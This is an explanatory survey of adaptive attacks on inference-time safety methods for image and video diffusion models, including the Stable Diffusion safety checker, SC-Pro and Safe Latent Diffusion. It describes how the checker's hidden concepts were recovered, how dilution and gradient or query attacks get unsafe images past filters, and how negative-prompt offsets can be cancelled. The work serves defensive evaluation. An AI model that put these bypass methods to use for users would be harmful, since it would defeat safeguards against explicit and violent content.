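# Adaptive attacks on inference-time safety methods for image and video diffusion models

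## How safety methods act during sampling, and what makes an attack adaptive

A text-conditioned diffusion model produces an image or video by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, guided by a written prompt. These models learn from very large sets of captioned pictures scraped from the internet. Kim and Qi (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the models also learn explicit and private material and can reproduce it on request. Developers can retrain a model to remove that ability, but this requires data and computing time and may damage the model's other abilities. An *inference-time safety method* leaves the weights (the numbers learned in training) unchanged and modifies or monitors the generation while it runs.

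These methods are easy to add to an existing model but hard to evaluate, because a person who wants a harmful picture can study the safeguard and look for an input that gets around it. An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defense and optimized against the defended system. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers working on image classifiers repeatedly found that defenses that withstood older attacks failed against attacks built for them.

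### From prompt to picture

Training starts from real images. Developers take an image $x_0$ and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so a small $t$ gives a slightly grainy picture and the largest $t$ gives pure noise. A neural network learns to predict the noise from the noisy picture and $t$. To generate a picture, the sampler starts with random noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise that the network predicts. Each repetition is one *denoising step*. Early samplers needed around 1,000 steps. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) describes later samplers that skip steps, which makes them faster but loses some quality.

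Doing all this on raw pixels takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, cite about five days on one high-end GPU for 50,000 samples from a pixel-based model. Their method, which became the basis of the open image model Stable Diffusion, uses a separately trained autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers, the *latent*, and its decoder turns a latent back into pixels. The denoising loop works only on latents, and the decoder runs once, at the end. As a result, a safety check that uses an ordinary image classifier has no finished picture to examine until the loop is over.

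A *text encoder* converts the prompt into a list of vectors, the *text embedding*. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, the denoising network uses these vectors through cross-attention at every denoising step. For each position in the latent, it computes a query, compares it with keys computed from the text vectors, and takes in a weighted mix of the corresponding values. The prompt affects the image only through the text embedding, which is why both defenders and attackers pay so much attention to it.

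Video models have the same parts on a larger scale. *Wan* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's open video model, describes a text encoder (umT5), a transformer that does the denoising, and an autoencoder that compresses a video by a factor of 4 in time and 8 in each spatial direction. An 81-frame clip at 1280 × 720 becomes a latent of 21 × 90 × 160 positions with 16 numbers at each, about a forty-sixth of the original count. Sampling typically takes around 50 steps. (Wan's network predicts a velocity, the direction from noise to data, and not the noise itself, but the loop has the same form.)

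### Classifier-free guidance

Most systems strengthen the prompt's effect with a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they randomly replaced the condition with an empty "null" token, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with and without a condition. At each denoising step the sampler runs the network both ways and combines the results:

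$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $z_t$ is the current latent, $c$ is the text embedding and $\varnothing$ is the null token. The first term is the noise that the network predicts without any prompt. The bracket is the difference that the prompt makes. The guidance scale $s$ sets how much of that difference to apply. As the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains, $s=0$ ignores the prompt, $s=1$ gives the ordinary conditional model, and $s>1$ also pushes the sample away from what the model would have produced unprompted. (Ho and Salimans write the formula as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)$, which is the same thing with $s=1+w$.)

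By Bayes' rule, the probability that a latent $z$ fits a prompt $c$ is proportional to $p(z\mid c)/p(z)$. If the noise predictions were perfect, the difference in brackets would be the gradient of the logarithm of that ratio, up to a scaling factor, so following it would move the latent towards regions that the prompt describes better. Real networks only approximate this, and Ho and Salimans note that their combined prediction need not be the gradient of any classifier. Stronger guidance also makes the samples less varied. In their toy example with three classes, it moves each class's samples away from the other classes and concentrates them in smaller regions.

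An older technique, classifier guidance, steers sampling with the gradient of a separately trained image classifier. Ho and Salimans noted that this could be interpreted as an adversarial attack on the classifier, since scores might rise either because the images improved or because the sampling process produced images that fool the classifier. The same doubt applies to any safety method that steers sampling with a classifier and is then evaluated with that same classifier.

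Guidance amplifies the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. *Wan* reports that these predictions become notably similar in the later stages of sampling, so the prompt has most of its influence early. Several defenses concentrate on the early steps for this reason.

### Where the defenses sit

A safeguard can change the guidance by adding another direction to the sum in the guidance formula. In the simplest version, the sampler also runs the network on the embedding $u$ of an unwanted concept and subtracts a multiple of the resulting direction, $\mu\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,u)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)]$. This added term is called *safety guidance*, and Safe Latent Diffusion is the best-known method that uses it. Someone has to name the unwanted concept in advance, and the text encoder has to represent it well enough for the direction to correspond to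 that concept.

*Projected text embeddings.* A *projection defense* acts before the sampling loop begins. Its designers collect the embeddings of unsafe phrases and treat their span as an "unsafe" subspace. The defense then removes the component of the user's embedding that lies in that subspace. If the columns of $U$ form an orthonormal basis of the subspace, an embedding vector $e$ becomes $e-UU^{\top}e$. SAFREE is the main example. The projection removes everything in the chosen subspace but leaves any unsafe meaning encoded outside it.

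*Activation steering* adds a fixed direction to the denoising network's activations, the intermediate vectors that each layer produces and later layers use to compute the prediction. Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling The REINS*, generate a set of videos, label them with a safety classifier, and find the direction in activation space that depends most strongly on the labels. They add this direction at a layer roughly halfway through the network, during the first half of the denoising steps, and rescale the result to keep the activations at their usual size. The method doesn't change the prompt, the sampler or the decoder.

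*Latent classifiers.* The noising formula has a useful rearrangement. Given the latent $z_t$ and the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon$ at any step, one can solve for the clean latent $\hat z_0$ that the network currently expects:

$$\hat z_0=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,z_t-\sqrt{\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_t}-1}\;\hat\epsilon$$

A *latent classifier* classifies this forecast and can stop the run before it finishes. *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* (2024) introduced Latent Variable Defense, a method of this kind for video. On one model in that paper, generating a full video took about 85 seconds, while the first three of its 50 steps took about five seconds.

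An *output classifier* checks the finished image or video after decoding. It has the most direct evidence of what was generated, and its decision doesn't depend on the prompt. But the operator has to run the whole generation before finding out that the output must be discarded, and the attacker needs only a harmful output that the classifier labels as safe.

Many deployed systems also screen or rewrite the prompt before it reaches the model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, class these as external safeguards, and those that modify the model's parameters or features as internal ones. A prompt filter can be combined with any of the methods above, but if it catches an attack prompt, testers can't tell whether the defense behind it would have stopped the attack.

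Guidance, projection and steering always return an image, so someone has to judge whether it is still harmful. A classifier either blocks an output or lets it through, so its failures are easier to count, although someone still has to check that what got through was unsafe.

### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker can type

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adds a *gray-box* attacker, who cannot see the weights but can extract the network's intermediate output at each denoising step. This access is a substantial advantage against a latent classifier, because it gives the attacker nearly the same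 information the classifier uses.

Kim and Qi call access to the diffusion model rare in practice, while Wei and colleagues call white-box conditions common because open-source projects publish their weights. The two surveys seem to cover different attackers. A company that sells a closed service keeps its weights private. The weights of Stable Diffusion and Wan are public, but a person who runs these models at home can delete an inference-time safety method instead of attacking it. White-box tests are most relevant to a hosted service that runs a public model behind a safeguard. An attacker can rebuild that system privately, use gradients to find a prompt that works, and submit it to the service like any other user. Partial knowledge of a system also helps, because text encoders are often public models that developers reuse unchanged. Kim and Qi list several attacks that don't use the diffusion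 model and rely largely on a text encoder or a substitute model.

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *hard prompts*, made of real vocabulary tokens, from *soft prompts*, made of freely chosen embedding vectors that correspond to no words. Gradient methods find soft prompts easily because vectors can vary continuously. But an attacker who can only enter text can't use a soft prompt, and rounding it to the nearest real tokens tends to ruin it. Soft prompts also transfer poorly between models. In a harmless test, the paper compared prompts optimized to make Stable Diffusion reproduce the content of a given photograph. On one image collection, hard prompts of eight tokens reached a similarity score of 0.697 and soft prompts of the same length reached 0.408, even though the model used for the search and the image generator shared a text encoder.

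If a soft prompt brings back forbidden content, the defended model can still produce it; if a hard prompt does, an ordinary user can also obtain it. A defense that resists hard prompts but fails against soft ones may be good enough for a hosted service, but its designers should expect better search methods to find more hard prompts that work.

### Static and adaptive tests

A *static attack set* is a fixed list of adversarial prompts, usually made against some other system, that the designers of a new defense reuse to test their own. This is convenient and lets readers compare defenses on the same inputs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) set a stricter standard in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They define an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is completely specified, using everything known about the defense and limited only by the threat model, which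 is the stated set of assumptions about what an attacker can see and do. They also warn against assumptions that favor the defense, such as a cap on the attacker's computing time. A defense is not more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

*Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* tested Latent Variable Defense on a static set of adversarial prompts. These were made by running an existing list of explicit prompts through SneakyPrompt, a program that searches for prompts that get past the safety filters of text-to-image systems. With classifiers monitoring the first 20 denoising steps, the defense reached roughly 95% detection accuracy on all three video models. The paper's explanation is that such prompts are typically designed to get the final sample past a filter, whereas this defense examines the steps before it. That is plausible, but the experiment did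 not include a search for prompts that would get past the latent classifiers, so it does not show how well the defense would withstand one.

### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers usually report results as an *attack success rate*, a term that covers several different quantities. Drawing on work on language models, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of these rates are between unlike things. A rate depends on which harmful goals the testers chose, what the attacker may do, how the testers combine the results of repeated tries, and the *judge* (the classifier, language model or person that decides whether an output is unsafe).

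The last item can change a number enormously. For a diffusion model, a new attempt can be as simple as the same prompt with fresh starting noise. The rate *per attempt* is the share of all attempts that yield unsafe content. The rate *per prompt* is the share of prompts for which at least one attempt does. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then $k$ attempts on a prompt succeed at least once with probability

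$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.05$ and $k=20$ this is about 64%. A paper could truthfully report 5% or 64% for the same defense.

One cannot always calculate the success rate per prompt from the rate per attempt, or the reverse. If instead 5% of the prompts succeed every time and the rest never do, both rates are 5%, however often the attacker tries. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a version of this when they sampled a language model repeatedly on 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures (a setting for randomness). The average success rate of a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the distribution of success across prompts changed greatly. For a safeguard on a public service, the rate per prompt, reported with the number of attempts, is usually more relevant because a determined user will try again.

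Metric names can be misleading. For example, Kim and Qi define "Erasure Success Rate" as the share of prompts whose output a classifier still assigns to the erased concept, so a lower rate means more successful erasure.

### The record from image classifiers

The case for adaptive testing comes from earlier work on *adversarial examples*, which are images that a classifier mislabels because of a change too small for a person to notice. Attackers find such changes by following the gradient of the classifier's error. Around 2017 many researchers proposed defenses, and many reported that gradient attacks failed against them.

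Athalye and colleagues found that attacks had stopped working against most of the defenses they examined because of *obfuscated gradients*. These defenses made the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples but did not eliminate the examples themselves. Gradients *shatter* when a defense contains an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding, and the attacker can get around this by substituting a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They become *stochastic* when the defense acts at random, because a gradient computed for one random draw is unreliable for the next. Here the attacker can average over many draws. Gradients *vanish or explode* when the defense feeds a network's output back into a network many times, in which case the attacker can rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the long chain of computation.

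*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* re-tested the nine defenses at the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, always within the original paper's threat model. One defense randomly resized and padded the image. Its designers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible. An attack that averaged over the randomness reduced accuracy to zero. Another defense, PixelDefend, used a generative model to clean the image first. Its designers thought an attack through the whole system was impractical because the gradients would vanish, but the new attack reduced accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

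In a third case, an attack that used less information exposed the problem. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its designers had reported 80% accuracy under white-box attack when they combined it with adversarial training (training the classifier on attacked images). Yet examples made on a different model, without access to the defended one, cut accuracy to 67%. An attacker with more information should never do worse, so the white-box attack had to be failing for some reason other than robustness. The re-test cut accuracy to 30%, below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

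The two defenses whose original claims held both used adversarial training. Those claims were modest, at 47% and 15% accuracy under attack.

After this, researchers began to run adaptive tests on their own defenses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no defenses had such a test in 2017, one third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They took thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences, almost all of which came with adaptive evaluations, and circumvented all thirteen. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. The usual fault was in the designers' testing method. Some had reused an attack that was adaptive against an earlier defense without considering what should change for the new one. Others had optimized a quantity that was a poor proxy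 for success, so even a perfect optimizer could have failed to find a successful attack. No single strategy worked on all thirteen defenses, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

The 2018 study covered every defense of its type at one conference, but the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so "thirteen out of thirteen" is not an estimate of how often defenses fail in general. The classifier attacks were also limited to tiny changes to a given image, whereas a person attacking a generator can type any prompt, which helps the attacker. But text comes in discrete tokens, which makes gradient search harder.

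An undefended diffusion pipeline already has all the causes of obfuscated gradients. Tokens are discrete, the starting noise is random, and the sampler passes its own output through the same network about 50 times. A gradient attack on a defended video model may fail for any of these reasons, and the failure will look the same as one caused by a robust defense.

### Why blocking every known attack is weak evidence

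Athalye and colleagues describe an asymmetry: an attacker needs to find one way through, while a defender has to show that none exists. Write $A$ for all the inputs that the threat model allows and $S$ for the ones in a test. Then

$$\max_{a\in S}\ \text{harm}(a)\ \le\ \max_{a\in A}\ \text{harm}(a)$$

and the measured value on the left can only understate the worst case on the right. With a static set the gap may be wide, because the prompts in $S$ are not even a serious attempt at the maximum. Someone selected them because they worked on a different system. A projection defense that removes the directions those prompts relied on will score very well on them, and the score carries almost no information about the directions that it left alone. If the designers also tuned their settings while watching the same list, they have in effect trained on the test.

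Inference-time safety methods are especially vulnerable to adaptive attacks because they leave the model's weights unchanged. The model can still generate anything it could before, and the safeguard only restricts how sampling can reach unsafe outputs. An attacker only needs to find an input for which the direction the safeguard adds is too weak, the subspace it targets is too narrow, or its classifier is wrong.

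An adaptive test narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because it also reports only the best attack someone found. Its value depends on how hard that person tried, and the thirteen defenses of 2020 show that designers attacking their own work tend to stop early. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on held-out test data. If the designers change the defense in response, the old attack joins the set of static attacks, and they need a new adaptive attack.

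## The image checker shipped with Stable Diffusion

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public on August 22, 2022. Three days earlier, the developers had added an output classifier to the code, usually called the safety checker. It replaces any finished image it classifies as unsafe with a black one. The developers did not document how it worked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, reconstructed its design from the public code and tested it.

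### How the checker decides

The checker relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for images and another for text. OpenAI trained the two together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. After Stable Diffusion has decoded an image, the checker runs it through CLIP's image encoder and gets a vector $v$ of 768 numbers. It then compares $v$ with 17 stored vectors $c_1,\dots,c_{17}$, each of which is the CLIP text embedding of a word or phrase for something unsafe. The measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors but not on their lengths:

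$$\cos(v,c_i)=\frac{v\cdot c_i}{\|v\|\,\|c_i\|}$$

Each concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. The checker blocks an image if its similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold.

To illustrate the comparison with invented three-number vectors, suppose the stored concept is $(1,0,0)$ and the threshold is 0.19. The image vector $(2,3,6)$ has length 7 and similarity $2/7\approx0.29$, so the checker blocks the image. The image vector $(2,6,9)$ has length 11 and similarity $2/11\approx0.182$, so that image passes. Both images contain 2 units of the unsafe concept, but the second has larger values in its other two components, which lowers its similarity.

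The checker also stores three "special care" vectors. When an image is close enough to any of these, all 17 thresholds drop by 0.01. In the example this would lower the threshold to 0.18, and the checker would block the second image too.

### What the audit found

The code contained the 17 concepts only as vectors, without the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words with a dictionary attack, a method also used to recover weak passwords from their scrambled form. They ran a long list of candidate words through the same CLIP text encoder and compared the results with the stored vectors, where a similarity of 1 meant an exact match. When no single word matched, the closest ones often suggested the right phrase. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came close on the other two, with similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. Encoding and comparing the words took around a minute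 on one GPU. The developers had also not documented which version of CLIP to use, so Rando and colleagues had to work that out themselves.

All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex, so the checker did not screen for violence or gore. Rando and colleagues easily generated violent images that passed it, including images of violence against children. The special care concepts described children, but they only tightened the thresholds for sexual content. The checker also did not restrict realistic pictures of real people.

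Sexual content also got past the checker. If nudity is one detail among many in a picture, CLIP's vector for the whole picture can be far from the vector for nudity. Rando and colleagues call this dilution. One of their prompts produced explicit images that passed about half the time, and they didn't need to know the checker's hidden concepts to write it. They suggest dividing an image into parts and checking each one.

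The checker also blocked harmless pictures. It rejected 8 of 15 images of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump near the concept "nsfw".

### Secrecy as a defense

The developers acknowledged that the checker was far from perfect. They said they had hidden the concepts so that users would not have to see explicit words. Rando and colleagues considered this reason fair but thought the disadvantages of hiding the concepts outweighed it. They cited an old principle of cryptography, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its components secret.

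The secrecy mostly affected people who built Stable Diffusion into products. They could not learn from any documentation that the checker let violence through, so they had no reason to add a second filter. Attackers could easily recover the list, and they did not need it for dilution. Rando and colleagues recommend that developers publish the limitations of their safeguards and give researchers a contact for reporting failures. They also think that removing sensitive pictures from the training data would probably prevent more misuse than any output filter.

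### Including the checker in the attack

For an attacker who can compute gradients, the words are irrelevant because the vectors themselves are public. The final decision to block or pass is a hard threshold, but the similarities behind it change smoothly as the image changes, so they have usable gradients. The checker is also fixed: it gives the same answer to the same image every time, and anyone can run a private copy. An attacker can therefore add the checker's similarities to the quantity that the attack minimizes:

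$$\text{loss}(a)=\text{distance}\big(\text{output}(a),\,\text{target}\big)+\mu\sum_i\cos\big(v(a),c_i\big)$$

Here $a$ is the attacker's input, $v(a)$ is the CLIP vector of the resulting image, and $\mu$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term makes the output harmful, and the second helps it pass the checker. The two terms conflict because lowering an image's CLIP similarity to explicit concepts may also make the image less explicit. The attack works to the extent that CLIP's similarities differ from a person's judgment of the image.

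In *AdvI2I*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment on models that edit a picture according to a text instruction. Their attack slightly alters the picture and leaves the instruction harmless. They first ran the attack without accounting for the checker, then added the checker's similarities to the attack's objective. The attack success rates below are the shares of 200 test pairs of picture and instruction for which a separate detector judged the output unsafe.

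| Editing model and content | Original attack, no checker | Original attack, checker on | Checker in the objective, checker on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpainting, nudity | 82.5% | 10.5% | 72.0% |
| InstructPix2Pix, nudity | 81.5% | 18.0% | 70.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpainting, violence | 81.0% | 31.5% | 71.5% |
| InstructPix2Pix, violence | 80.0% | 32.5% | 70.5% |

The checker stopped seven out of eight otherwise successful attempts at nudity on the inpainting model when tested against the original attack, but very few once the attacker took the checker into account. Testing against only the original attack would therefore have overstated the checker's protection. Zeng and colleagues also trained the stronger version with random noise to get past a different defense, but the noise is unlikely to explain a jump from 10.5% to 72.0%.

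The violence rows are odd because the checker has no concept for violence. The test pictures were mostly of human bodies and came from a collection labeled "sexy", so the checker may have blocked the violent images for showing bare skin.

### Attacks without the checker's weights

Keeping a checker's weights private makes attacks harder. In *Universally Unfiltered and Unseen*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) optimized a single background patch against Stable Diffusion's checker, then used the same patch against two other checkers, which they treated as unknown. They generated four images for each of 61 test cases. At least one unsafe image passed Stable Diffusion's checker in 98.4% of cases, compared with 54.1% and 36.1% for the other two. If success requires all four images to pass, the rates are 95.1% for Stable Diffusion's checker and 14.8% and 4.9% for the others.

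An attacker who can send repeated queries can make up much of this difference. *Mirage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) attacked Stable Diffusion's checker without using its weights or thresholds, though it did use the list of concepts that Rando and colleagues had recovered four years earlier. The attack used a different public version of CLIP to push the input away from those concepts, then made small random changes to the input and resubmitted it until an image passed.

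An attack counted as successful if an image passed the checker within 20 queries and was similar enough to the attacker's target. With explicit photographs as targets on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an attack that only imitated the target succeeded 4.5% of the time. Adding the concept list raised the rate to 7.5%, and adding the queries raised it to 79.5%. Almost all of this gain came from the queries, which a service can limit. The list helped more when the target was a written description, raising the rate from 40% to 58% before any queries.

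The choice of classifier also mattered. Against a vision transformer trained directly to label images as safe or unsafe, the same attack, again with photographs as targets, succeeded only 18.0% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 28.0% on the larger Stable Diffusion XL, but 81.5% on another image generator, Kandinsky 2.2. A classifier's result with one generator may therefore not hold for another. Shi and colleagues also show an example of the attack working on image-to-video generation, but they give no success rate for video.

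### SC-Pro: checking nearby images

One response is to keep the checker but run it on more than one image. *SC-Pro* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that adversarial inputs are fragile. If an attack prompt only just gets an explicit image past the checker, a slight change to the prompt embedding or starting noise may produce an image that the checker catches.

SC-Pro makes 16 versions of the user's input, generates an image from each, and runs the checker on all of them. It releases the requested image only if the share that passes is above a threshold. In the "spherical" variant, the altered inputs are random points at a fixed distance from the original. In the "circular" variant, they lie on a circle through the original in a randomly chosen plane. Neither variant requires training.

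On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the built-in checker, prompts from the SneakyPrompt attack passed 67.3% of the time without SC-Pro and 18.7% with its spherical variant. For a set of human-written sexual prompts, the rate fell from 48.7% to 12.3%. These bypass rates count every image that passed, including any that turned out harmless. The share of harmless prompts that the system blocked also rose, from about 1% to 11%.

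Generating 16 images is also slow, taking 65 seconds on the GPU that Park and colleagues used. They offer a version that takes 2.5 seconds by probing with a one-step model, a small model trained to imitate the full one in a single denoising step. However, this version let through 54.8% of the human-written prompts, more than the checker did alone.

None of those attacks targeted SC-Pro, but Park and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack that did. It optimizes the average result over many random variations of the input, which is the standard way to attack a randomized defense. The bypass rate rose from 18.3% to 59.8% against the spherical variant and from 22.5% to 51.7% against the circular variant. Prompts optimized against the spherical variant bypassed the circular one 53.9% of the time. Park and colleagues conclude that SC-Pro "still performs effectively", and it does still help, since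 the prompts that bypassed the spherical variant 59.8% of the time bypassed the plain checker 93.1% of the time. But the adaptive attack more than tripled the spherical variant's bypass rate, so the rate under that attack is the better guide to whether SC-Pro can be relied on.

They also note that the attack took seven days on one GPU to find 200 prompts. That is about 50 minutes per prompt, and people can share the prompts that work.

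For image editing, the adaptive attack passed SC-Pro only 1.6% to 13.1% of the time. This is weak evidence for the defense because the adaptive attack also did poorly against the plain checker, where its versions passed 6.6% and 41.0% of the time, compared with 80.3% for the original attack. Park and colleagues acknowledge that it was difficult to make the optimization converge. A competent attacker would have used the original attack instead, which passed SC-Pro's spherical variant 24.6% of the time.

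### Larger classifiers

Another response is to replace the checker with a vision-language model, which takes an image and text together. Several groups have fine-tuned such models to judge images against a written safety policy. This fixes the narrowness that Rando and colleagues found, because an operator can add violence or another category by describing it in the policy. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained models on images labeled by human experts and used them to moderate text-to-image models. Their main comparisons measure accuracy and how well the models adapt to different policies, not resistance to attack.

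*ShieldGemma 2* (ShieldGemma Team, Google, 2025) describes a classifier with 4 billion parameters that covers sexual content, violence and dangerous activities. The team advertises "adversarial" training data, by which it means borderline images generated from prompts on which an older classifier disagreed with a larger model. Training on these images improved the combined score for precision and recall by about two and a half points for both danger and violence. The team reports no attack optimized against the finished classifier.

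*UnsafeBench* (2024) tests PerspectiveVision, a fine-tuned vision-language model that covers 11 categories, against adversarial changes to images. The test used images that the model had classified correctly before they were changed. Afterward, its accuracy averaged 95.2% on the benchmark's own images and 91.2% on a separate set of AI-generated ones. These averages seem to combine adversarial changes with random noise, which is much easier to withstand. The test also altered existing images directly, so it did not involve an attacker working through a generator.

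Meta got a much worse result when it attacked its own classifier, Llama Guard 3 Vision, which screens images that users send to a chatbot. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), small gradient-based changes to the images raised the classifier's error rate on harmful content from 21% to 70%.

Commercial moderation services keep their weights private, and published tests of them have used simpler methods. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) applied basic edits to pornographic images that each service had flagged. Inverting the colors made Amazon Rekognition pass 44.0% of the images it had flagged, compared with 8.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-based moderation service and 6.3% for Google's SafeSearch. These edits used no knowledge of the classifiers, so an attacker who tailored edits to a particular service could probably do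 better. However, someone using a hosted image generator cannot edit an image before the output classifier checks it, and has to get the generator to produce one that passes.

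## Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion

An output classifier can only release or withhold a finished picture, whereas a guidance method tries to change the picture during generation by altering the formula that makes the output follow the prompt. The simplest guidance method is the negative prompt, a Stable Diffusion feature that lets a user name something to keep out of the picture. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) is a more elaborate version designed for safety. Both use what the model has learned about the unwanted concept, so they work only if the model can still draw it.

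### Replacing the unconditional prediction

At each denoising step, let $\epsilon_c$ be the noise that the network predicts with the user's prompt, $\epsilon_\varnothing$ the prediction without any prompt, and $\epsilon_u$ the prediction for a description of the unwanted concept. In this notation, ordinary classifier-free guidance is:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

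A negative prompt replaces the unconditional prediction with $\epsilon_u$ in both places:

$$\tilde\epsilon_{\text{neg}}=\epsilon_u+s\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_u)$$

The sampler now starts from the unwanted concept and moves away from it, towards the user's prompt. This takes no extra computing time, since the network still makes two predictions per step. Rearranging the terms gives the difference from ordinary guidance:

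$$\tilde\epsilon_{\text{neg}}=\tilde\epsilon-(s-1)\,(\epsilon_u-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

A negative prompt subtracts a fixed multiple of the unwanted concept's direction. For a given latent, it subtracts the same amount whatever the user typed.

Suppose a single axis measures how unsafe a prediction is. The unconditional prediction scores 0, the prediction for the negative prompt scores 1, and the prediction for a mildly suggestive prompt scores 0.4. The guidance scale is 7.5, a common setting. Without a defense, guidance amplifies the suggestive prompt's score to $0+7.5\,(0.4-0)=3.0$. When the negative prompt's prediction replaces the unconditional one, the result is $1+7.5\,(0.4-1)=-3.5$, well on the safe side of zero.

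To get back to 3.0, an attacker needs an input with a score $x$ such that $1+7.5\,(x-1)=3.0$, which gives $x\approx1.27$. The defense is an offset that a stronger input can cancel. The attacker has to raise the input's score by $(s-1)/s$ times the negative prompt's score, here about 0.87. A higher guidance scale $s$ barely changes the required increase, because $(s-1)/s$ never exceeds 1.

The attacker needs an input that scores higher than the negative prompt, and the example does not show whether one exists. A real prediction contains thousands of numbers, and the network responds nonlinearly to changes in its input. Experiments are needed to determine whether attackers can find such inputs.

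### A safety term with a memory

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, keep the unconditional prediction and add a third one for the unwanted concept. This means three network evaluations per step where ordinary guidance needs two. The sampler subtracts a safety term $\gamma_t$ inside the guidance formula:

$$\tilde\epsilon_{\text{SLD}}=\epsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing-\gamma_t)$$

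$$\gamma_t=\mu_t\,(\epsilon_u-\epsilon_\varnothing)+s_m\,\nu_t$$

The weight $\mu_t$ controls how strongly the term acts at the current step. The sampler calculates it separately for every number in the latent:

$$\mu_t=\begin{cases}\min\big(1,\;s_S\,|\epsilon_c-\epsilon_u|\big)&\text{if }\epsilon_c-\epsilon_u<\lambda\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

(The paper prints "max" where this formula has "min", but its text describes a cap at 1.) The threshold $\lambda$ determines which numbers the term changes. The scale $s_S$ is in the hundreds or thousands, so the weight reaches its cap almost everywhere the term acts.

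The second part of $\gamma_t$ is a memory of earlier steps, which starts at zero and changes after each step:

$$\nu_{t+1}=\beta_m\,\nu_t+(1-\beta_m)\,\gamma_t$$

If the first part of $\gamma_t$ stayed constant at $g$, $\gamma_t$ would grow towards $g/(1-s_m)$, which is twice its initial size when $s_m=0.5$. SLD therefore pushes harder against an unsafe direction that persists over many steps.

SLD also has a warm-up period, during which the memory builds up but the sampler does not yet apply the safety term. Schramowski and colleagues included it so that the picture's composition could form first and SLD would change only the details. The disadvantage is that the prompt has most of its influence in those early steps.

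SLD works on the same axis if the axis represents one number in the latent that the unwanted concept raises. Without the memory, the prompt at 0.4 gives $7.5\,(0.4-0-1)=-4.5$, close to the $-3.5$ from the negative prompt. This fits the paper's observation that SLD's strongest setting often behaves much like a negative prompt.

With a threshold of $\lambda=0.01$, an input that scores 0.9 gives $-0.75$, but an input that scores 1.1 is past the threshold, so the safety term disappears and the result jumps to 8.25. The threshold is meant to turn off the safety term for parts of the image that the prompt doesn't move towards the unwanted concept, but in this example it also turns it off for an input that overshoots the concept. The strongest setting has $\lambda=1.0$, so it would still correct the input at 1.1 and reduce the result to 0.75.

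### Strength and its cost

SLD comes with four strength levels and a default description of what to avoid, which lists 20 terms, including "hate", "violence", "nudity", "drug use" and "weapons". Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* gives this text and explains how users can read and edit it, so anyone attacking a service that runs the default version can look up what it steers away from.

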